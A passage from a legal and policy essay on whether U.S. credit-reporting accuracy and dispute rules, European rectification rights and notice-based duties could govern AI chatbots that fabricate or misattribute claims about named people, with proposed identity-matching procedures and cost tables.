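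The split could affect the suit against Eightfold, which moved from California state court to federal court. Kistler and Bhaumik do not identify any false information about themselves, so their injury is less obvious than that of someone labeled a possible terrorist. They can argue that they lost the chance to correct what employers saw. If the federal court found that injury too speculative, it would generally have to send the case back, and a California court would then have to choose between the conflicting rulings.

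### What courts weigh

No statute or regulation contains a complete checklist of reasonable procedures. The CFPB's 2012 examination manual, which Selya cites, mentions how an agency screens its suppliers, matches their information to people, prevents duplicate entries and tests accuracy. In the cases, courts have considered:

- how much harm an error could do, and what it would cost to prevent
- whether the source was reputable, and what the agency knew about its methods
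- whether disputes, complaints or earlier errors had warned the agency of a wider problem
- which identifiers it compared, and which others it had or could easily have requested
- whether the record or report contained a large discrepancy, such as a different date of birth
- whether the source had merged two people or the agency had made the link itself
- how common the person's name is
- whether the agency audited its vendors and spot-checked its reports
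- how often its reports were wrong or disputed, and how quickly it corrected them

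## Disputing and correcting what a system says

Even an agency with reasonable procedures will make errors about some people, so the FCRA also lets people look for them and have them fixed. Suppose the commercial background report on Thomas Keller lists another man's theft conviction.

### Seeing the file

Under the U.S. Code's *Disclosures to consumers* section (15 U.S.C. 1681g), Keller can ask the reporting agency for everything in his file and where it came from. The agency must also name everyone who obtained a report on him in the past two years for employment, or in the past year for other purposes. The U.S. Code makes this free if he asks within 60 days of a notice of adverse action.

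When someone asks for their file, a consumer reporting agency does not have to disclose "risk scores or predictors". So if a court held that Eightfold's Match Score is a consumer report, an applicant who asked for her file might see her job history but not her score. She would be more likely to see the score in the copy of the report that an employer must give her before rejecting her.

### Thirty days to investigate

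The dispute procedure is in the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* (15 U.S.C. 1681i):

1. Keller tells the agency which item is wrong or incomplete. The agency can't charge him for looking into it.
2. Within five business days, the agency must tell the furnisher about the dispute and pass on all the relevant information he sent.
3. The agency has 30 days to investigate. It gets up to 15 more if Keller sends relevant information during that time, unless it has already found the item to be wrong or unverifiable.
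4. If the item is inaccurate, incomplete or impossible to verify, the agency must correct or delete it and inform the furnisher.
5. Within five business days of finishing, the agency must send Keller the result and a revised report. If he asks, it must also describe how it checked and whom it contacted.

An agency can end an investigation early if it reasonably decides the dispute is frivolous, for example because Keller sent too little information. It must then tell him why and what information is missing.

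The duty to delete unverifiable items helps Keller a great deal. In a defamation suit he would generally have to prove that the statement is false, but here the agency must delete an item if nobody can confirm it. The duty is most useful against claims that have no basis. The theft conviction is real, so the investigation helps him only if the agency also checks the defendant's date of birth.

The agency can restore a deleted item only if the furnisher certifies that it is complete and accurate, and the agency must tell Keller within five business days. It must also have reasonable procedures to keep the item from reappearing. Keller can have the agency notify employers who received the item in the past two years and anyone else who received it in the past six months. If the agency sides with the furnisher, he can add a short statement to his file, and later reports that contain the item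 must note that he disputes it.

### The employer's notices

The manager in Columbus must give Keller a copy of the report before she rejects him because of it. The U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports* does not specify how long before. The agency may take 30 days to investigate a dispute, and a warehouse with a night shift to fill may not wait that long. If Keller had applied to be an interstate truck driver and his only contact with the company had been an emailed application, he might get no advance copy, because for some transportation jobs the employer only has to notify the applicant within three business days after the rejection. Landlords and lenders don't have to provide an advance copy either, only a notice afterward.

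One federal provision (15 U.S.C. 1681m(b)) already covers information that does not come from a reporting agency. If a lender refuses Keller a car loan partly because of what a chatbot wrote about his character, the lender must tell him that he can ask for the reasons. If he asks in writing within 60 days, the lender must disclose "the nature of the information". That could be as little as "a criminal conviction", but it would tell him where to start looking. The provision covers personal credit but not jobs or apartments.

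### How well disputes work

Disputes worked for most people who filed them in the FTC's study of credit reports. But those people had a trained helper, and others have had much more trouble.

ProPublica describes the case of Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant whose credit report showed a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. Her score fell by about 85 points. She disputed the debt twice with the three national bureaus and then complained through the CFPB, and all three answered that they had verified the debt. In December 2025 she tried again by certified mail and enclosed a letter in which the loan's account manager stated that she was not responsible. TransUnion replied by postcard that it did not believe the request came from her. She sued in January 2026. ProPublica later reported that TransUnion had settled soon after the story appeared and that Equifax and Experian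 were still contesting the case.

In 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers to handle disputes covering 38 million items. If each worked 2,000 hours that year, they had about 32 seconds per item, which is not enough time to read a letter from a loan manager. Software may have settled many of the disputes, and TransUnion says it has since added staff.

The most detailed allegations are in a lawsuit that the CFPB filed against Experian in January 2025. According to the CFPB's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc* page, Experian routinely just forwarded disputes to the furnisher and did what the furnisher said, even when Experian had evidence that the furnisher was unreliable. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center called such investigations "terrible and perfunctory" in NCLC's *Experian Accused of Improperly Investigating Disputes, Threatening Consumers’ Access to Credit*.

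The bureau also alleges that deleted debts reappeared because Experian often failed to recognize them when a different company later reported them. Experian denies the allegations and says it investigates every dispute thoroughly. The CFPB has continued this case, although Goodwin notes that it dropped six others under the FCRA.

People who can't resolve a dispute with a bureau can complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint. ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20 percent of these complaints in the consumer's favor in 2024 and less than 1 percent in 2025. TransUnion's rate had roughly halved by October 2025. Equifax's rate did not drop similarly, and Equifax had agreed to a consent order on its dispute process days before the change of administration. The timing suggests that supervision matters, though complaints to the CFPB are not the same as disputes under the statute.

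The bureaus reply that many complaints are illegitimate, and the CFPB now largely agrees. PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* (2026) reports that the agency announced changes to its complaint system on June 24, 2026. Complaints about credit and consumer reporting had risen from about 150,000 in 2019 to more than five million in 2025, an increase the CFPB attributes partly to credit repair firms, social media influencers and AI tools that file on people's behalf. The agency also says the three bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints with a correction or other non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million. It acknowledges that companies defined this category differently, which makes the figure hard to interpret.

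The CFPB now tells people to dispute an error with the credit bureau before they complain, which could cause arguments over whether they did. In the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), about 90 percent of the people who complained said they had already filed a dispute. Equifax had a record of one in about 37 percent of complaints, and TransUnion in about 30 percent. The report also found that the bureaus had sent some nearly identical replies more than 1,000 times.

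### What a chatbot's deployer would investigate

Now suppose the theft conviction is in the AI answer, and the deployer has the same duties as a reporting agency. Keller would first ask for his file, but there may not be one. The statutory definition of a file, which Access Reports reproduces, covers information on a person that an agency has "recorded and retained", "regardless of how the information is stored". A deployer might keep conversations in which users asked about Keller, and a search index that contains pages about him. A lawyer could argue that the model's parameters also store information about him, but nobody can print out everything they encode about one person.

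Telling Keller who had received a report would be easier, since the deployer may know which accounts asked about him. But that would give him the names of curious neighbors and former girlfriends as well as employers.

The deployer would also have trouble reproducing the error, because the answer can change each time someone asks. Suppose the false conviction appears in 5 percent of answers. An employee who asks the question 20 times has a 36 percent chance (0.95 to the power of 20) of never seeing it, and would have to ask 59 times to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. For the same reason, one clean answer after a correction doesn't show that the problem is gone. Keller's screenshot or a link to the manager's conversation would be much better evidence that the system made the claim than the deployer's own attempts to reproduce it, and the deployer should not reject his complaint just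 because it gets a different answer.

To find the cause, the deployer needs the passages that the system gave the model for that answer. If one of them contains the claim that the applicant is a thief, the source page is wrong. If the passage is about another Thomas Keller, the page may be correct, and the error came from the search or from how the model combined the passages. If no passage mentions theft, the claim came from the model. Asking again with web search turned off can help confirm this.

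Contacting the furnisher is harder when the furnisher is a website. A lender has an ongoing relationship with a credit bureau and must by law respond to disputes the bureau forwards, but a local newspaper has no such relationship or duty to the deployer of an AI system. If the deployer had to delete every disputed claim that a publisher did not confirm within 30 days, accurate news would disappear from AI answers whenever a publisher didn't reply.

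The FCRA's rules for resellers may fit better. A reseller combines information from other agencies without keeping its own database for future reports. When someone disputes an item, the reseller has five business days to determine whether it caused the error. If it did, it must fix the report within 20 days of receiving the dispute. If not, it must pass the dispute on to the agency that supplied the item. A deployer could likewise check for and fix its own errors, such as a biography that merges different people. But if the error came from a newspaper story, there would be no agency to send the dispute to.

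### What each correction leaves behind

A deployer can intervene at several points, and none of the fixes is complete.

| Correction | When it helps | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Change the source page | The page is wrong or outdated | Copies on other sites; models trained on the old version |
| Exclude the page from answers about this person | The page is about someone else | Other pages with the same claim; anything the model learned in training |
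| Block the name in the output | The system keeps inventing new claims | No information on anyone with that name, true or false |
| Block one claim about the name | The same false claim keeps coming back | Rewordings and new false claims |
| Edit or fine-tune the model | The claim appears without a search | Other phrasings of the question; possible damage to related facts |
| Retrain without the page | The model learned the claim from that page | Fabrications, which came from no page |

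When the source is wrong, correcting it is the most thorough fix, because it also helps people who read the page directly. But this doesn't help Keller if the newspaper correctly reported another man's conviction. He needs the deployer to use that page only in answers about the convicted man, which requires the system to identify which Keller a question is about.

Editing changes some of the model's parameters so that it stops producing a particular statement. Fine-tuning does this by training the model further on examples of the desired answer. Both are better suited to consistent errors than to fabrications. A model that has no information about Keller has no stored claim to remove. It may make up a theft in one conversation and a bankruptcy in the next, and training it not to mention the theft would not stop it from making up the bankruptcy.

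Corrections also have to last. The deployer may replace the model within months, and its search engine keeps finding new pages. Experian allegedly failed to recognize a deleted debt when a new furnisher reported it, and a deployer could fail in much the same way if another website repeated the theft story. James Keene and Robby Starbuck both say that Google's systems produced new false statements after they had complained. To prevent this, the deployer would have to store the correction, along with details that distinguish Keller from his namesake, such as his date of birth, and would then have a file on him after all.

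A chatbot's deployer has one advantage over a reporting agency, which notifies earlier recipients of a correction only if the person designates them. The deployer could send a correction to every user who was logged in when they asked about Keller, without revealing their names to him. The manager might then learn of the mistake before she fills the job.

### The names ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT would stop mid-answer with an error message when it reached the name "David Mayer". They soon found other names that had the same effect, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

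At least two of these people had complained about falsehoods. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT described him as a criminal in a bribery scandal, when he had been the whistleblower. Turley, a law professor, had written about a sexual harassment accusation against him that ChatGPT made up. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it restored that name within days.

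The block stopped ChatGPT from inventing more claims about Hood, but also from explaining that he was the whistleblower. It affected everyone else with his name too. If 1 in 50,000 people is called Thomas Keller, as in the earlier example, about 6,800 Americans share the name, and blocking it to protect one of them would hide all the others, including a famous chef in California. A block can also interrupt unrelated work, such as sorting a class list that includes a David Faber. Someone could even hide a blocked name in a web page's text to keep ChatGPT from summarizing the page.

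A narrower filter could block answers that combine the name with a particular accusation. This would have helped Hood, because the false claim that he had been convicted was specific and recurring. For Keller, the filter would have to block "theft" in answers about him but not in answers about the man who pleaded guilty, so the deployer would again need to tell the two men apart.

The AI companies' own policies reflect these limits. In 2025 OpenAI told people in its privacy policy that they could request a correction through its privacy portal or by email if ChatGPT's output about them was wrong. It warned that it might not be able to correct every error, in which case they could ask it to remove their personal information from ChatGPT's output. Anthropic promised in its policy to make a reasonable effort to correct false output about a person, but also warned that this might not be feasible.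 Google takes requests to remove content for legal reasons through a form that covers its AI products as well as search.

### The right to rectification in Europe

In the European Union, a person can ask for an AI answer about them to be corrected without showing that it is a consumer report or that anyone used it to make a decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway, covers most organizations that process personal data. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and organizations must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, and the organization generally has a month to respond. It must also tell anyone who received the data about the correction, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate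 effort.

The privacy group noyb has tested these rules twice with complaints against OpenAI. The first, filed with Austria's data protection authority in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything else about him too.

The second, much more serious complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen in Norway who asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. noyb (2025) pointed out in the complaint that the story was invented, but that his hometown and the number and sex of his children were correct, and the age gap between the boys was roughly right. Those details would make the rest more convincing to someone who knew him slightly. Holmen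 complained to OpenAI and, according to noyb, got a template answer.

By the time noyb filed the complaint in March 2025, OpenAI had added web search to ChatGPT, which no longer called him a murderer. Dawn reported that noyb argued the false information was still in the system. That is hard to prove, because a model can produce a sentence without storing it. But web search makes the story less likely to reappear without ruling it out, and the original conversation still existed.

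The complaint asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model so that it "produces accurate results" about Holmen. Taken literally, the second request could further harm his privacy, because OpenAI would have to teach the model true facts about a man who has never been in the public eye. It would be better for the model to decline to answer questions about him.

No authority is known to have decided the case. In the complaint, noyb argued that Norway should handle it because OpenAI's Irish office had no real control over ChatGPT, and it accused Ireland's Data Protection Commission of protecting companies "by inaction". The case went to the Irish commission anyway, which noyb says has been the lead authority since June 2025, and it was still there in October 2026. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the commission's September report on its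 supervision of AI, groups its observations on the technology under six headings, which include transparency and automated decision making but not accuracy.

It is unclear whether the GDPR even applies to such output. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen and Per Meyerdierks ask whether every invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data, and suggest that it depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. ChatGPT's answer about Holmen would probably count as personal data under that test, because it gave his full name and hometown and nothing in it suggested that it was a story.

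European law therefore gives someone in Keller's position in Munich or Oslo a much broader right than the FCRA gives Keller, but so far a less definite procedure. "Every reasonable step" does not specify whether OpenAI should fine-tune, filter or abstain. Under the FCRA, an agency that can't verify a disputed item has to delete it.

### A duty to act on notice

Eugene Volokh's 2023 article *Large Libel Models?* proposes a narrower rule. Under this rule, if someone tells an AI company that its system is making a specific false and defamatory statement about them, the company would have to take reasonable steps to stop it and could be liable if it does nothing. Volokh suggested adding a filter that checks the system's output for the statement. The rule would resemble the takedown system in American copyright law, except that the company would block a statement its own system generates instead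 of removing something a user posted.

This rule would fit existing defamation law well. After a specific complaint, someone at the company can be expected to know about the problem, so a public figure could more easily prove actual malice. The rule also doesn't require the company to predict every falsehood.

The main objection is that people will use the rule to get rid of true statements. A politician, for example, could dispute a chatbot's accurate statement that he was convicted of a crime. Checking the complaint would cost the company money and ignoring it would risk a lawsuit, while deleting the sentence would cost almost nothing. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court refused to make websites liable for users' posts after being notified of them, reasoning that websites would then tend to remove anything that drew a complaint.

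The surge in credit complaints strengthens the objection. A credit repair firm can file thousands of disputes hoping to get some accurate debts removed from credit reports, and AI tools make this cheaper. A company that removes negative search results would have a similar incentive to dispute accurate AI answers in bulk.

But an AI company has ways to limit the damage. It could require the person to identify the statement and explain what is wrong with it, much as an agency can drop a dispute that lacks enough information. Many of the worst errors are also easy to check. If ChatGPT attributes a murder conviction to Holmen and the company can find no source for it, the company can remove the claim without losing anything. If a court record supports the conviction but the dispute is about who was convicted, the company can ask for a date of birth. And if it can't tell who is right, it could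 borrow from the FCRA and report that the person disputes the claim, rather than delete it or repeat it without qualification.

Removing a true sentence from an AI answer does less harm than removing the article behind it, because readers can still find the article online. The harm is greater if the company blocks all answers about the person, or if most readers no longer look beyond the answer. A duty to act on notice would therefore work better if the company had to address the specific statement and could not comply by blocking the person's name.

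The rule would do little for Keller unless he knew about the answer. Holmen found the murder story because he asked ChatGPT about himself, but a system can give different answers to the same question, so Keller could look himself up and see nothing wrong.

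## Reasonable procedures as a specification for AI deployers

Keller may lose a job because of an answer he never sees, so a system that describes him accurately protects him more than a right to correct its errors. The FCRA's accuracy duty could apply to AI deployers even if the rest of the law never does. Under this proposal, a deployer whose system describes named people would have to follow reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy, whether or not it is a consumer reporting agency.

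A false sentence would not automatically break this rule, just as an inaccurate report does not automatically make an agency liable. Employers also would not need Keller's permission, and neighbors could still ask about him. Congress or a state could enact the rule, an employer could write it into a contract with an AI vendor, or a deployer could adopt it as an engineering goal.

James Andrews, a business professor, makes a similar argument in The Regulatory Review's *What Starbuck v. Google Reveals About AI Liability* (2025). He compares Google's defenses against Robby Starbuck with those of the credit bureaus before 1970, which also said they could not verify their sources. After the FCRA passed, he writes, the bureaus stopped using gossip from neighbors and did not suffer the disruption critics had predicted. Andrews would place duties on whoever can verify the information, or on the company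 that aggregates it if nobody can. But he is mainly concerned with the origin of training data, and well-documented training data would not have helped Jeffery Battle, because Bing linked a Wikipedia page about a real convict to the wrong man.

### Is the phrase specific enough?

A good specification tells an engineer what to build, lets an outsider test the result, and demands more care where more is at stake.

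"Reasonable procedures" is too vague to tell an engineer what to build. The full wording of section 607(b) is a little more helpful, because it requires accuracy of information "concerning the individual about whom the report relates". A report about one Thomas Keller doesn't meet that standard if it includes a claim that is true only of another. Checking each statement separately, as FActScore does, therefore doesn't measure the accuracy that the section requires.

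Outsiders can test a system's accuracy without seeing inside it. *PeopleSearchBench* (2026), a benchmark from the makers of Lessie, a people-search product, compares four tools on 119 searches, such as one for senior machine learning engineers at Google in the Bay Area. A language model splits each search into separate conditions and checks every person the tools return against live web pages. Its judgments agreed well with human annotators' (a kappa of 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

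Lessie came first in its makers' own benchmark, which is a good reason to have independent testers. The benchmark's method may also underrate people with little online presence, and it doesn't test whether a profile mixes two people. But the benchmark shows that a tester needs only ordinary access to a product to check its answers. Testing the deployer's procedures is harder, because an outsider can't see what the deployer checked before the answer appeared.

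The main strength of the phrase "reasonable procedures" is that it adjusts to the stakes. "Reasonable" already means weighing the harm of an error against the burden of preventing it, so a deployer can put little effort into checking Keller's soccer team and much more into checking his alleged theft conviction.

"Reasonable procedures" is therefore a good objective, but it needs a more detailed list under it. Most of that list can come from what courts have looked at in background-check cases.

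| Procedure | Related factor in the cases | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Settle who the question is about before writing | Which identifiers the agency compared | How often the system picks the right person, asks, or picks the wrong one |
| Require a second identifier before attaching a damaging claim | Which identifiers it had or could have requested | Merged answers prevented and correct claims withheld |
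| Tie each claim to a source about that same person | Whether the source or the agency made the link | Share of claims that are true of the person described |
| Abstain when the sources describe several people | Large discrepancies within a report | Share of abstentions that were right, and share of necessary abstentions that happened |
| Test on sets of namesakes | How common the name is, and how often reports were wrong | Merger rate for rare, common and very common names |
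| Log outputs and the passages behind them | Audits and spot-checks | Share of disputed answers that staff can reconstruct |
| Treat repeated complaints as notice of a systemic fault | What disputes had revealed to the agency | Time from the first complaints to a fix, and how often the error returns |

### Settling identity before writing

Some systems already check for ambiguous names. *mimeo* (Kassis, 2026) describes an open-source tool that collects an expert's public work from the web and writes a profile for AI agents to use. Before it gathers anything, the tool runs one web search and asks a language model whether the name could mean several people. If it could, the user picks one, or, if no user is present, the tool stops and asks for a clarifying detail.

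A chatbot could likewise ask the manager in Columbus which Thomas Keller she means. But Kassis designed the check for well-known people, and it could fail for private ones. If only the Keller who pleaded guilty appears on the web, a search finds a single candidate and the name looks unambiguous. To catch this, the system has to compare what it found with something the manager knows about her applicant, such as his age or last employer.

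*Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) describes a more gradual method for an assistant that remembers facts about people. When a first name fits several of them, the system scores each candidate. A person in the current conversation gets one point, someone closely linked to that person gets up to one point, and a recent mention adds at most a quarter of a point. The system converts the scores into probabilities and answers only if it has the requested fact about someone whose probability reaches a set threshold.

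With the paper's settings, a candidate who leads the only other candidate by one point gets a probability of 88 percent, and one who leads by a quarter point gets 62 percent. A deployer describing job applicants would need other clues, such as city, employer and age. It could also set a different threshold for each kind of claim, perhaps 70 percent for a soccer team and 99 percent for a conviction. The thresholds would be meaningful only if the deployer had checked that the system is right about 99 times in 100 when it reports 99 percent.

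### A second identifier for damaging claims

Under a second-identifier rule, the system would attribute a conviction, eviction or similar claim to Keller only if some detail besides his name matched. For example, the manager's question and the court story would have to share a birth date, a middle name or an employer. A matching city would not be enough, since one or two people with records in the earlier example share Keller's name and live in Columbus.

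Even a strong second identifier can be too little to identify someone with a common name. The CFPB says that in 2019 it settled a case against a screening company that allegedly matched some criminal records by name plus either a birth date or an address. In the CFPB's *Statement Regarding the Advisory Opinion to Curb False Identity Matching*, the director warned against the "thoughtless application" of any loose matching criteria. A sensible rule would require more matching details for a common name like James Smith than for a less common one like Thomas Keller.

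Models can use such details well when they have them. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When Names Cross Scripts*, tested five models on historical people from the Mongol world, including five pairs of different people whose names were written identically, such as two people called Oghul Qaimish. The models got all 25 answers about these pairs wrong when given only the names. When they also had a description of each person from a historical source, they got 24 right and abstained once.

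Five pairs is a tiny test, and Keller's local paper may offer much less detail than a historical source. In another result, the model Qwen3-8B correctly used descriptions alone to tell two people apart in ten cases, but merged them when it also saw their names. So a deployer could try having a model compare two descriptions with the names hidden before it writes anything.

### Sources about the same person

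The Munich court that ruled against Google found the company "certainly capable of verifying" an AI Overview against its own sources without contacting anyone, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. The first source in both Overviews was a law firm's article that never mentioned the publishers. A program that searched the cited page for their names would have caught this.

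Kassis tested a somewhat stronger check, which compares each quotation in a profile with the saved text of its source and drops the quotation if the wording differs too much. The check removed 41 of 311 quotations. When Kassis turned it off, 2 of the 36 quotations in the finished profiles were invented. With the check on, none of the 34 were invented, but the tool credited one to the wrong source.

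Kassis calls a quotation that passes "attested" rather than "verified", because a match doesn't prove who spoke or that the page is about the right person. A quotation from a story about another Keller's guilty plea would pass. The deployer therefore also has to track whom each page describes. When its software cuts a news story into passages, it could label every passage with the defendant's age, street and employer from the opening paragraph, so the model still receives them.

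### When to abstain, and how to test it

Researchers can score how well a model declines to answer. In *Select, Don't Train* (2026), models choose which of several candidates a name refers to, and may answer "None of the Candidates". Precision is the share of those refusals that were right, and recall is the share of cases with no correct candidate in which the model refused. Larger models without extra training for the task generally had the best precision, but several models had low recall because they refused too rarely. A deployer should publish both numbers, because a system can get perfect recall by refusing every question.

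The grader also has to detect when a system mixes up information about two people. *MemFail* (2026), a set of tests for AI memory systems, includes questions about one person when the essay in the system's memory is about another. An answer that uses details from the essay counts as a failure to abstain, however plausible it sounds.

Chiang and Lee took their shared names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which is easy but yields mostly people with Wikipedia articles. For private people, a deployer could recruit volunteers who share a name and borrow a design from *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), which pairs a clear question with an ambiguous one that lacks the identifying detail. The clear question could be whether Thomas Keller, the logistics supervisor born in 1981, has a conviction, and the ambiguous one would leave out his job and birth year. A good system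 would answer the first if it has a source and ask for more information on the second. The paper also pairs questions about real people and things with questions about invented ones, and a deployer could use such pairs to test for fabrication.

Making the answer key takes some work. For *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (2026), two native Chinese speakers judged whether 80 pairs of identically named authors were the same person. They agreed on 70 and disagreed on 4, and one of them could not verify the other 6. They settled all ten by discussion. Volunteers can at least confirm which facts are about them.

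The deployer should break the results down by how common the name is, because a low average could hide many mergers among people with common names such as Maria Garcia.

### Logs and complaints

In the Eighth Circuit's *Fraase v. Advantage Credit Bureau* (2026), neither side produced a record of what the court website had displayed when Advantage ran its search, so the parties argued over whether employees had seen the twins' different license numbers. An AI answer is even harder to reconstruct because it may be different the next time someone asks. The deployer would need to save the question, the passages, the answer, the model version and the identifiers that matched.

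This is feasible for a small developer. Kassis's tool writes rejected quotations to an audit file and saves a summary of each run. Logs about named people are sensitive, so a deployer should restrict who can read them and delete them after a fixed period. *Eighth Circuit Affirms That Consumer Reporting Agencies May Reasonably Rely*, from the law firm Foley & Lardner, similarly recommends that screening companies audit vendors, train staff and document their procedures, even though Advantage won.

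Complaints are most useful if staff sort them by cause. If ten people each complain that the system attributed a namesake's conviction to them, there is probably one fault in how it matches pages to people. If the deployer corrects only those ten answers, an eleventh person will have the same problem. The deployer could decide in advance how many similar complaints trigger an investigation of the system itself.

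Reasonable procedures also require a deployer to accept complaints in whatever form they arrive. According to PPC Land, the Munich publishers' lawyer emailed Google on February 2, 2026, and Google replied that it could not process the email and pointed to an online form. The lawyer used the form the same day. Google asked for further information on February 24, two weeks after a similar Overview had appeared.

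### What a second-identifier rule costs

Preventing mergers has a price, because the system will also withhold correct answers. The following numbers are illustrative.

Suppose people ask a system 100,000 questions about named individuals, and 20,000 of those questions involve ambiguous names. The system merges two people in 2,000 of the ambiguous cases and answers the other 18,000 correctly. The deployer then introduces a rule requiring a second identifier, which stops 90 percent of the merged answers but also withholds 15 percent of the correct ones.

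| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Merged answers | 2,000 | 200 |
| Correct answers given | 18,000 | 15,300 |
| Correct answers withheld | 0 | 2,700 |
| Share of given answers that merge two people | 10% | 1.3% |

The rule prevents 1,800 merged answers but withholds 2,700 correct ones, or 1.5 for each merged answer prevented. It is worth having if a merged answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as withholding a correct one. The next table shows the total harm, counting each withheld correct answer as 1.

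| Harm of one merged answer | Total without the rule | Total with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,900 |
| 1.5 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 4,700 |
| 100 | 200,000 | 22,700 |

The rule makes things worse if the answers are about which soccer team Keller coaches, because a merger then does about as much harm as a missing answer. It is clearly worthwhile if they are about theft, since Keller can lose a job because of a merger, whereas a withheld answer means the manager has to call the county clerk.

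Some withheld answers matter a great deal. A parent who looks up a babysitter and doesn't learn of her real assault conviction may be worse off than one who is shown someone else's conviction and checks it. In such cases the system should not withhold the record entirely. It could report that a record exists under that name, list which details match and which don't, and explain how to find out whose it is.

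The average of 1.5 is also a poor guide to how strict the rule should be, so the deployer should compare each stricter version with the one before it. Suppose a stricter version stops 95 percent of mergers and withholds 30 percent of correct answers. On average it loses 2.8 correct answers per merger prevented, which still seems acceptable for criminal records. But compared with the original rule, it prevents only 100 more mergers and loses another 2,700 correct answers, or 27 for each additional merger prevented.

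The rule also becomes less worthwhile as the system improves. If only 200 of the 20,000 answers were merged to begin with, the original rule would prevent 180 mergers and withhold 2,970 correct answers, or 16.5 for each merger prevented. A deployer that never updates its rule could withhold many correct answers for little benefit.

The credit bureaus' stricter standard for public records, which took effect in July 2017, was a rule of this kind. In *Quarterly Consumer Credit Trends*, Clarkberg and Kambara (2018) found that civil judgments, until then the most common public record, disappeared from a large sample of credit records, and tax liens fell by 49 percent. Bankruptcies hardly changed because their records already had enough identifiers to meet the standard.

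Nobody seems to know how many of the deleted records had been attached to the wrong person, so there is no real equivalent of the 1.5. Lenders probably lost little. About 89 percent of the people with judgments or liens also had a payment at least 90 days late on their record, so a lender could still see that they had trouble with debt. Readers lose less from a withheld claim when they can learn something similar in a safer way.

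People with common names would be harmed more. After the Munich ruling, Manic (2026) predicted in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says* that answer engines would become cautious and stop naming ambiguous businesses. A plumber named James Smith could lose customers if answer engines stopped naming him too. Deployers can limit this harm by withholding only the damaging claim and answering the rest of the question.

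Deployers have little commercial reason to get the balance right. The manager is their customer and notices when the system doesn't answer. Keller isn't in the conversation, and neither of them may ever learn that an answer was wrong. So a deployer that listens only to its users will probably tolerate too many mergers. This is the best argument for making the rule a duty rather than leaving it to the market.

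### Objections

Critics can fairly object that "reasonable" is vague and that courts will apply it in hindsight. By the time a jury hears about Keller, he has lost the job, and comparing two birth dates seems like an obvious precaution. The case law doesn't solve this, since one court accepted Advantage's explanation that discrepancies were common and another rejected a similar explanation from LexisNexis. A deployer's best protection is a written procedure and test results that predate the error and show what the deployer knew and why it chose its threshold.

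The accuracy part of the standard is less vague than many other demands on AI, because a court file shows whether a court convicted this particular Thomas Keller. The law firm ZwillGen criticized a draft policy on deceptive AI for assuming that a "best" output exists, when reasonable people disagree about how to summarize a document or give advice. That criticism doesn't apply to the conviction, but it does apply to a summary that calls him "difficult to work with", and a deployer may do better to leave such judgments out.

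A deployer might also cite the Fraase ruling, which lets an agency rely on a source that it reasonably believes is reputable, and argue that it only repeated a newspaper. Sometimes that should be a good defense. If an established paper reports the wrong Keller's age and employer, nobody can expect the deployer to investigate the story itself. But the Eighth Circuit was dealing with an official repository of court records. The web as a whole has no comparable reputation, so the deployer would have to explain why it trusted the particular site. The defense also doesn't cover connections that the system makes itself. If two accurate pages describe two men and the answer turns them into one, the deployer caused the error, as Trans Union did with Sandra Cortez.

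Because of the word "possible", the standard rises as better technology makes more accuracy attainable. A procedure that was careful in 2024 could look negligent in 2027. This is partly an advantage, because a law that had fixed the best method of 1970 would be useless now. The word "reasonable" limits how fast the standard rises, because a new method may be too expensive for the errors it prevents. For the standard to be fair, a court should judge an answer by the methods available when the system wrote it.

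More troublingly, better identification can mean more surveillance. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that typically starts from a person's full name and affiliation and searches the web for everything else. Its profiles were more than 90 percent accurate, took less than ten minutes and cost under $3 each. Maximum possible accuracy doesn't require a deployer to keep a file like this on every Thomas Keller in the country, because the deployer can also avoid errors by writing less. The duty should apply to the claims a system makes. When a user supplies identifiers to settle one question, the deployer need not store them in a permanent profile.

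Small deployers that rent a model and can't inspect it can still follow most of the procedures in the table, because those happen outside the model. A small company can choose its sources, ask the user for an employer or birth year, filter the output and keep logs. Kassis's tool and the checker in *PeopleSearchBench* both work with rented models. But a small company can't retrain a model that guesses too often, or know in advance how an update will change the model's behavior. It may also lack the money to recruit hundreds of namesakes, so it would help if an industry group or public agency built a shared test set.

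### Safe harbors, standards and audits

A safe harbor protects a company from liability if it follows listed procedures. It would give deployers certainty but little reason to do more than the list requires, and the list would become outdated. The CFPB avoided these problems when it condemned name-only matching in its 2021 opinion. As JD Supra notes, the bureau did not specify which procedures would be sufficient, and it warned that the opinion created no safe harbor for poor matching that used several identifiers. That kept companies from using a weak formula as a defense, but it also meant a careful company couldn't be sure it had done enough.

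A safe harbor could depend on results instead. For example, a court could presume that a deployer's procedures are reasonable if the system merged people in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers on a recent independent test. The deployer would lose the presumption if it had ignored complaints about the same fault. Keller could also try to show that the test had little to do with his case, perhaps because it included only people with unusual names.

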